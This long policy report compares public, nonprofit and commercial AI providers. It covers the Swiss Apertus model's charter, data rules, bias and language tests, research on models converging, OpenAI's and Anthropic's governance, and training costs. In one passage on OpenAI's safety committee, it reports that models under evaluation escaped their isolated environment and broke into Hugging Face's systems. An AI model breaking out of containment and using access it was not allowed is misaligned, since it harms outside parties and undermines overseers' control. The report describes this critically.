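The public did not write the charter, but the team asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, whether chatbots should follow each article. Average agreement was about 91%, or 97.3% excluding people who were neutral or unsure. With the same exclusion, support was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article that bars the AI from giving licensed advice, such as a doctor's or a lawyer's.

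These numbers are weaker evidence of a public mandate than they look, because few people would object to clear and accurate answers, and the main question gave respondents no way to propose missing articles. Their ranking of the articles in a second task is more informative. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and ranked collective decision-making, one of the most recognisably Swiss articles, relatively low. The team plans to invite wider participation in revising the charter.

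The charter also had a limited role in training, where only 226 of the 4.2 million example answers dealt with it directly. The team's recommended instructions for chatbots include a summary of the charter, but anyone who runs the model can leave those instructions out. In Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, the lead developer Imanol Schlag says that apart from the charter and some data in Swiss German and Romansh, "our model has nothing else specifically Swiss".

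The charter has no clause on advertising, commissions or purchases, and that gap also matters for the woman with the slow laptop. Its clause against "unhealthy dependencies" does bear on attempts to prolong use.

### Different rules for data

Apertus differs more clearly from commercial models in how its team treated the people whose writing it was trained on. According to Swissinfo, technology giants have long exploited people's data, including copyrighted material, without consent. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor at the École Polytechnique, says hidden, underpaid workers in developing countries often compile this data. The Apertus team used only openly available sources and respected robots.txt, the file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. If a website was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed its pages from copies of the web that others had collected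 years earlier.

The team filtered out personal information and toxic text, and dropped fine-tuning data with restrictive licences. It also excluded some words from the training score to stop the model from memorising long passages. This worked even for books the model had seen 128 times. Of 10,672 test passages, the model closely reproduced 22. These came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that appear online in many slightly different copies.

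These rules clearly benefit writers and website owners, but their effect on the advice users get is uncertain. A newspaper that makes its money from its articles has more reason to block crawlers than a shop that hopes AI models will recommend its products. A builder that respects these refusals could therefore end up training its model on a more commercial selection of the web.

### What the bias tests found

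In December 2025, journalists from Switzerland's public broadcaster reported that Apertus reproduced stereotypes found in commercial systems. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, they asked Apertus to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it produced a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. ChatGPT described women and gay and bisexual people with words such as "empathetic" and men with words such as "rational". Apertus gave similar answers but added that "every person is unique".

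This was a spot check, and the article doesn't give the number of prompts or repetitions, so it cannot establish how often Apertus stereotypes people or whether ChatGPT does so more. The article's figures on hiring tools, which favoured male names 85% of the time and penalised men of colour in every test, come from a University of Washington study, not from the test of Apertus. Bettina Messmer, one of Apertus's main developers, told the journalists that the team had filtered the training data but that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity.

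Hernández-Cano and colleagues report results from BBQ, a more systematic test with questions about people from different social groups. The questions often don't give enough information to answer, so a model relying on stereotypes will pick the wrong person. The larger version of Apertus answered 67.4% correctly, compared with 72.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3, 74.5% for Google's Gemma 3 and 78.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3. But ownership does not explain the ranking, since OLMo 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, scored 76.6%, ahead of both Meta's and Google's models. Apertus's lower score may partly reflect weaker comprehension, because a model can also fail a question by misreading it.

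Such biases are common across the industry. The AI-testing company Giskard examined 23 models, including some from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in ten languages and found that every one reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). The 2025 results may not apply to version 1.5 of Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative, the joint project behind the model, has since released.

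### Political opinions

Swiss voters can fill in an online questionnaire to find candidates who share their views. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to this questionnaire with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre. Neither a model's country of origin nor the openness of its weights predicted its position.

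The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another slightly more (92.3%) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). The score uses squared differences, which makes agreement look high. The typical gap was about 28 points between two models and 34 between two politicians, on a scale where "yes" counts as 100 and "rather yes" as 75.

The models' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to how they would vote. Barmettler also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, using summaries from the official booklets. Google's Gemini refused almost every time. The others mostly moved towards the centrist parties, but they differed from one another far more than they had on the questionnaire. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 97.9% of votes, though its training data may have included some of the results. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, matched it in 60.4% and voted yes only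 three times, rejecting both progressive and conservative proposals. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time.

Profit-seeking companies therefore already offer some variety in political judgement. The study included no Swiss model, so it does not show whether the charter changed Apertus's opinions. A charter that favours consensus and gradual change might well lead a model to vote as many commercial models already do.

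### Neglected languages and local knowledge

Public builders have a better record with languages other than English. About 40% of Apertus's training text is non-English, compared with an estimated 10% for current models, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. AI Singapore has built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested how well models translate between German and six written forms of Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. From the standard form of Romansh into German, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, scored 35.6. Apertus also did better with the regional forms. But it still makes basic mistakes. When Swissinfo tried Apertus, the model mistranslated the Romansh word for "grandfather"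 and wrote awkward Italian.

A model can know a language without knowing much about the country where it is spoken. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested "sovereign" models, which their builders present as national alternatives to American ones. They took questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The Swiss figures below come from the Apertus team's own test of regional knowledge, so they can't be compared with the other rows.

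| Questions about | Locally built model | Correct | American model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | GPT-4o | 81.7% |
| France | Mistral-123B (Mistral) | 95.2% | GPT-4o | 98.1% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | GPT-4o | 87.6% |
| Thailand | Typhoon 8B (SCBX) | 45.8% | GPT-4o | 72.7% |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | 67.2% | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% |

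Only the Chinese model beat its rivals on questions about its own country. Size explains some of the gaps, since Typhoon is far smaller than the leading American models, but it can't explain the gap between Apertus and Llama 3.3, which are equally large. A model from AI Sweden, a national research centre, also did much worse on questions about Norway than GPT-4o, Mistral's model and Qwen, although its builders had adapted it for Nordic languages.

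Most of the locally built models in the table come from companies, so comparing them tests the effect of nationality more than ownership. The German benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), which also groups models by region, tested whether they could correctly identify 4,788 positions held by 64 German parties. Small European models had a median accuracy of about 31%, compared with 59% for medium-sized and large ones. A public builder with a modest budget may produce a model that works well in a small language but is less accurate on local politics than a large foreign model.

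### How alike models are

Models also give similar answers on subjects other than politics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of phone cases.

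In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rarer ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Fires, trains, glaciers and calligraphers were rarer. Answers about time also varied less than answers about most of the other topics they tried.

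Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very different. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the measured similarity may therefore come from answering the same request, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

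Shared mistakes are worse for someone seeking advice than shared metaphors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance predicts.

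Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how much they agreed. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 62% agreement between two models of average accuracy from the same company, and 60% if they come from different companies. Agreement rises to about 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. A public model may therefore disagree with commercial ones partly because it is less accurate, and may agree with them more as it improves.

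Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, but others may have been misjudged in the same way 20 times.

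### Why models converge without a shared profit motive

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and text written by other models could explain the similarity, though companies' secrecy makes this hard to check. Apertus is easier to examine because its training recipe is public. The recipe includes several things that make models more alike, and none of them depends on the developer having shareholders.

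The first is training data from the web. Builders train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, and the models learn ways of answering from them as well as facts. Many online buying guides earn commissions from retailers. If most pages about slow laptops end with a list of new ones, a public model can learn to answer the same way, even if no one pays its builder to recommend products.

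Builders also train on the output of one another's models. Nearly 300,000 of Apertus's example answers came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. About a tenth of the examples came from the chip company Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data. Qwen3-32B picked out the controversial questions, wrote some of the answers and graded them. The team checked its grading on deliberately worsened answers, which Qwen also wrote. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, because it shares some of their mistakes. A mistake that Qwen tends to make could therefore have gone unnoticed at every stage, including the check.

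Shared measures of what people like narrow the range of answers further. The reward model that scored Apertus's ordinary answers was a version of Llama, trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. Jiang and colleagues found that such models predict people's ratings less well where tastes differ. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher because 60% of people prefer it. If the penalty for moving away from the original model, *β*, is 0.05, the fine-tuning formula multiplies the odds of that style by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. The model then uses that style 98% of the time, so the other 40% of people rarely get the style they prefer.

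Finally, builders use many of the same benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. The Apertus team revised its mix of example answers eight times and tested each version on its benchmark suite. This process selects for what the tests measure, such as exam knowledge and mathematics, and gives builders no way to select for advice that the tests don't cover.

A public or nonprofit builder could avoid some of these influences by collecting its own examples and ratings, but that costs money. Changing the model's instructions is a cheaper remedy, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied.

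### Advice when money is at stake

Researchers have measured stereotypes, translation and local knowledge in public and nonprofit models, but have done much less to compare how these models behave when someone could profit from their behavior. The tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list for Apertus cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, culture, bias and safety, but not product advice, flattery or attempts to prolong use. Cheng and colleagues tested companies' models for flattery, so their experiments cannot show whether a public builder's model would flatter less.

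The charter cannot replace such tests, since Barmettler found that models' stated positions did not predict how they voted. Still, a public provider that refuses commissions has no financial motive to tilt its model's advice after training, which is a good reason to expect some difference. But this depends on who runs the model. Swissinfo gives e-commerce as one possible use of Apertus, and a shop that downloaded it could add any instructions it liked.

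Flattery may be harder for a public provider to avoid. In September 2026, the Apertus team announced that it would receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). The feedback could make Apertus less dependent on judgements from Llama and Qwen. But people tend to rate flattering answers highly, so training on their ratings could also make Apertus flatter users, as commercial assistants already do.

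A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put several hundred questions like the laptop buyer's to public, nonprofit and commercial assistants, and count how often repairing, borrowing or doing nothing comes up in each one's answers. They would need to test the companies' models with and without their shopping features, to separate trained behavior from a sponsor's influence. They would also have to check each model for the relevant facts, since a weak public model might leave out the memory upgrade only for lack of information that the laptop accepts one.

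## Do founding purposes survive money and politics?

An AI provider founded for a public purpose can later replace it with another. This mission drift often begins with a need for money, though governments, donors and members can also cause it. OpenAI is the longest-running test case among the leading AI developers. It began as a charity in 2015, and in June 2026 it took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public.

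### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want Google to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders set up a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, so its board had the final say. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court if the board abandoned the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

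OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion, according to law professor Jones in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised only $130.5 million in donations, according to *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees who opposed its later restructuring. Jones argues that OpenAI's own breakthroughs made fundraising harder, because potential donors could invest in its competitors instead.

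In 2019, OpenAI decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. Investors had to accept that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company also capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

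Investors still could not overrule the board, but OpenAI now needed them to keep investing. Jones compares them to a lion that lies down with a lamb until food becomes scarce. He also thinks the profit caps were so high that they had little effect in practice.

### The board dismisses Altman

In May 2023, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. That November, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned shares and expected a chance to sell some.

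Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board's legal powers had not changed, but staff and an investor had forced it to reverse the dismissal. A law firm's review later found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or finances, had caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of a conflict between profit and its mission.

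### The argument over restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would manage its own operations. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital and that investors wanted a simpler structure. It promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best-funded in history. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI replied that the coalition had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

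The Not For Private Gain letter answered that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one means to that end. It argued that a stronger competitive position therefore didn't justify giving up the nonprofit's control, and that no payment to the nonprofit could make up for the loss. The public would also lose protection, because attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, while only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated benefit. The letter accepted that a company might build AGI responsibly, but objected that OpenAI had created its safeguards to withstand pressure from investors and now wanted to drop them because of that pressure.

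OpenAI had a reasonable point about money, since a charity without enough computing power would have had little influence over the most capable models. But the same argument could justify dropping any safeguard that investors disliked.

OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised restructuring that October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court, because his office had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

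- The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director, may not sit on the company's board.
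- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The restructuring removed the profit caps and a promise that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The signatories worry that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

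Shareholders also gained the power to remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it.

| Date | Who could overrule OpenAI's managers | Pressure for money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Donations fell far short of the founders' pledges |
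| 2019 | The nonprofit's board, which also controlled the new company | Computing power and staff would cost billions |
| November 2023 | The same board on paper, but staff and Microsoft forced it to back down | Staff owned shares, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's investment |
| December 2024 (proposal) | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | Investors wanted a simpler structure |
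| October 2025 | A board appointed by the nonprofit, which can also stop releases; shareholders can remove some directors | OpenAI wanted to be able to sell shares to the public |

### How the conditions have worked

Musk had sued to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In June, OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a public share sale.

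The trial produced evidence that the nonprofit can still restrain the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff.

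The nonprofit and the company also share most of their directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. These directors therefore have to supervise their own decisions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's in September 2026, six weeks before the deadline for the nonprofit to have a second director who wasn't on the company's board.

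Directors can have personal interests too. The review reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. So a nonprofit's leaders can gain from its business even though the law stops them from sharing its surplus. These shareholdings do not prove that OpenAI overpaid.

For the woman with the slow laptop, the main weakness is that the mission-only rule covers only safety and security. A retailer's commission would probably count as neither, so the power to stop a dangerous model does little to protect ordinary advice. In February 2026, less than four months after the restructuring, OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT. The earlier structure might have allowed this too, since the nonprofit could have approved advertising to pay for its research.

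### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a profit-seeking company whose stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Because it was never a charity, no attorney general could impose conditions like those placed on OpenAI. It relies instead on a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect that purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

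Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust could elect four of the company's seven directors. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of those four seats was empty in October 2026. The trust's three directors could therefore only tie with the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

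Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that month, registered the shares it planned to sell. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of shares, only one of which Anthropic would sell to the public. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a single special share would give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only after enough founders have left.

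This arrangement protects Anthropic's purpose better from new shareholders than from the founders. If the founders changed their minds about advertising, for example, the trust could replace directors, but it might then have to persuade employees not to side with the founders. Employees' shares could influence whom they supported, as they may have done at OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic also needs a great deal of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

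*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, an ordinary company. It concludes that all three put money before mission when the two conflict, because AI costs so much to build. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with that view.

### A test at the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, even though the company risked losing government work. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon.

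In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the difference to each company's purpose. A "socially oriented" for-profit pursues its mission through its own business, and a nonprofit or trust supervises it. An "income-generating" for-profit runs a competitive business and passes money to a nonprofit owner, which spends it on good causes. Carlsberg and its foundation work this way.

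Eldar and Ørberg put Anthropic in the socially oriented group. Its trust receives no profits to spend on charity, so the company's managers can't easily defend a doubtful contract by pointing to the good the money will do. They think OpenAI moved into the income-generating group in 2025. Its foundation has promised $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI, and the profits from a military contract could help pay for that.

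The two companies behaved as this theory predicts, but other explanations fit equally well. Anthropic's founders have strong views about safety and may have refused for that reason, whatever the company's legal form. There is no public evidence that the trust took part in the decision. OpenAI also negotiated over safety limits, and its company still has the same formal mission as its nonprofit. One dispute involving two companies is not enough to separate the effect of their structures from the effect of their leaders. But it shows that a company can put a stated principle ahead of a large customer, which counts against Lévesque's claim that money always wins.

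The theory implies that a charity's stake in a business may make skewed commercial advice easier to justify. Suppose a retailer pays an assistant's provider $20 for each laptop the assistant sells, and a charitable foundation owns 26% of the provider. If the provider paid out the whole fee to its shareholders, the foundation would receive $5.20. A manager could then present the commission as a contribution to medical research.

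Little of this money has reached good causes so far. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. However, the foundation had completed its restructuring only two months before the end of the year, and it has since promised to spend much more.

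### What a government can do without owning a provider

Governments can also push a provider away from its purpose. For example, the US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for 18 days. The government did not own the company, and neither the founders' votes nor the trust could prevent the withdrawal. A nonprofit or cooperative in the United States would have been just as exposed to the controls.

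Government ownership would give officials finer and less visible control. Everyone could see that Anthropic's models had disappeared, but ministers who appointed a provider's managers could ask them to change the assistant's instructions or the grader that scores its answers in training. A welfare assistant might then mention a costly benefit less often, and claimants would have no way to tell. A private company can also challenge an order in court as a violation of its freedom of expression. A government agency would find that case much harder to make.

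Public bodies have some safeguards that companies lack, such as parliamentary hearings and public-records laws. A private provider might also secretly give in to officials to keep a contract. Government ownership is most dangerous when the government can appoint the managers, set the budget and keep the model's instructions secret.

### Protecting a public provider

The BBC's charter, which some supporters of public AI admire, lasts about a decade at a time, but ministers still decide how much money the broadcaster gets. In 2010, the British government froze the licence fee, which pays for the BBC, for six years and made the broadcaster take over the cost of the World Service. In 2022, it froze the fee again for two years. A similar charter could stop a minister from dictating an AI model's answers but leave the provider anxious to please whoever sets its next budget.

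Funding for several years at a time should reduce that anxiety. The US Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years in advance for this reason. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed the money, soon announced it would close. Advance funding can protect a provider from routine bargaining over annual budgets, but a determined majority can take the money back.

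Joint ownership by several countries offers stronger protection, because no single government can close the provider or replace its managers. CERN, the European physics laboratory, kept operating after Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. *Airbus for AI* suggests that each country run its own version of a shared model. Joint ownership would protect an AI provider less under this arrangement, because each government could still put pressure on the organisation that adapts the shared model for local users, even though the shared model itself would be protected. The provider might also depend on American chips, which the United States can restrict.

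Openness can add to these protections. Apertus's builders published its weights and the charter they used in training. If a future Swiss government ordered changes, researchers could compare the new version with the old one, and a library could keep running the old one. Political interference would be easier to detect and some users could avoid it, though openness would not prevent it.

### Donors who want something back

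A nonprofit with no shareholders may still depend on a few large donors, as OpenAI did early on. According to OpenAI's later account, when its founders were discussing a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. OpenAI says he withheld funding during the negotiations and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries. The other founders refused Musk's terms and kept control, but after he left the board in 2018, OpenAI needed investors even more.

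Donors can also influence a nonprofit without a seat on its board. In research published in 2021, the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied comments on proposed US regulations. Soon after a company's charitable foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. Companies may partly choose to fund groups that already agree with them, so the donations need not have changed anyone's mind. But the public would still hear the company's view from an apparently independent source.

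A large customer can have similar power. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. For years, that company has earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Firefox still blocks many advertising trackers, so Google's money has not controlled every decision about the browser. A nonprofit AI provider in the same position could limit how much of its income comes from any one source, and refuse money from anyone whose products its assistant might recommend. Both rules would make it harder to raise money.

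### Members who stay away or sell

Cooperatives have no outside owner to make them abandon their founding purpose, but their members may take little interest in how they are run, as the falling attendance at READ-COOP's annual meetings suggests. If most members stay away, managers and a few active members can change the cooperative's direction with little opposition.

Members may become interested again when someone offers them money. Britain's building societies were savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers. After a 1986 law let them become ordinary companies, several of the largest did so, and their members received shares or cash, often worth hundreds of pounds or more. Some people opened accounts only to collect these payments. By early 2009, none of the converted societies was still an independent bank, because other banks had bought them or the government had nationalised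 them.

An AI cooperative could face the same temptation. If it had a million members and investors offered $5 billion for it, each member would receive $5,000. The laptop buyer might vote to sell, since $5,000 is probably more than she would ever lose to skewed advice about computers. The new owners could then lift the cooperative's ban on commissions, and future users, who had no vote, would get worse advice.

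Nationwide, the largest building society, weakened this temptation from 1997 by requiring new members to agree to give any payment from a conversion to charity. Its existing members narrowly rejected conversion the following year, and it still belongs to its customers. An AI cooperative could adopt the same rule when it is founded, before anyone stands to gain a lot of money by voting against it.

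## Can public and nonprofit builders afford competitive models?

A provider that keeps its founding purpose still needs a model people want to use. Critics such as Lockwood doubt that public bodies can find the staff and chips to build one. Two builders have published enough detail to test that doubt: the group of Swiss institutions behind Apertus, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 is a Seattle nonprofit, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, that develops the fully open Olmo models.

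### What a training run costs

Builders measure training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained a model with 32 billion parameters in 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, and puts the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. The table applies the same price to Apertus and to a version of SEA-LION, the Singaporean project that adapts existing models. The SEA-LION figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

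| Model | Parameters | Text in the main training stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 (September 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million | about $12 million |
| Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | 70 billion | 2 trillion more | about 1.5 million | about $3 million |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | about 1.4 million | about $2.75 million |
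| SEA-LION v3, built on Meta's Llama | 70 billion | 0.2 trillion more | about 76,000 | about $150,000 |

These prices cover little beyond the final training runs. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, a project whose final run cost $2.75 million would cost about $15 million in total. Ai2 also had help from a US government supercomputer, Frontier, which used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate artificial training text for Olmo 3, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). That is more than three times the GPU-hours in the final runs, though the hours are not equivalent because Frontier has a different type of chip.

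The Swiss figures are similar. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the main training of both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the whole project, worth about $18 million at the same price.

Builders also have to pay salaries on top of computing costs. The Apertus 1.5 report lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors, many of them at universities that would employ or train them anyway. Ai2 has about 200 staff, though not all of them work on language models. An organisation that had to hire 50 researchers at $300,000 each would pay them $15 million a year, as much as it spent on computing.

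Training a model like Apertus or Olmo therefore costs tens of millions of dollars, which a government or a large foundation can afford. A cooperative with a million members could too, at perhaps $30 each, but READ-COOP's 255 members could not. The largest companies operate on a much larger scale. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than 5,000 times the $152 million that Ai2's biggest public project has over five years.

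### How far behind the models are

Federico Magnolfi, whose company Artificialy builds products with Apertus, told Ibrahim that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. This is a practitioner's estimate, but test results also suggest that the model was behind.

Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 with other downloadable models. They turned off "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before they answer. The first four models in the table come from public, nonprofit or university-led projects. A European research consortium built EuroLLM, and K2-V2 comes from a university founded by the government of Abu Dhabi. The last three models come from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

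| Percentage correct | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Olmo 3.1 (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) | EuroLLM (22B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 49.1 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Mathematics | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
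| Exam questions in many languages | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

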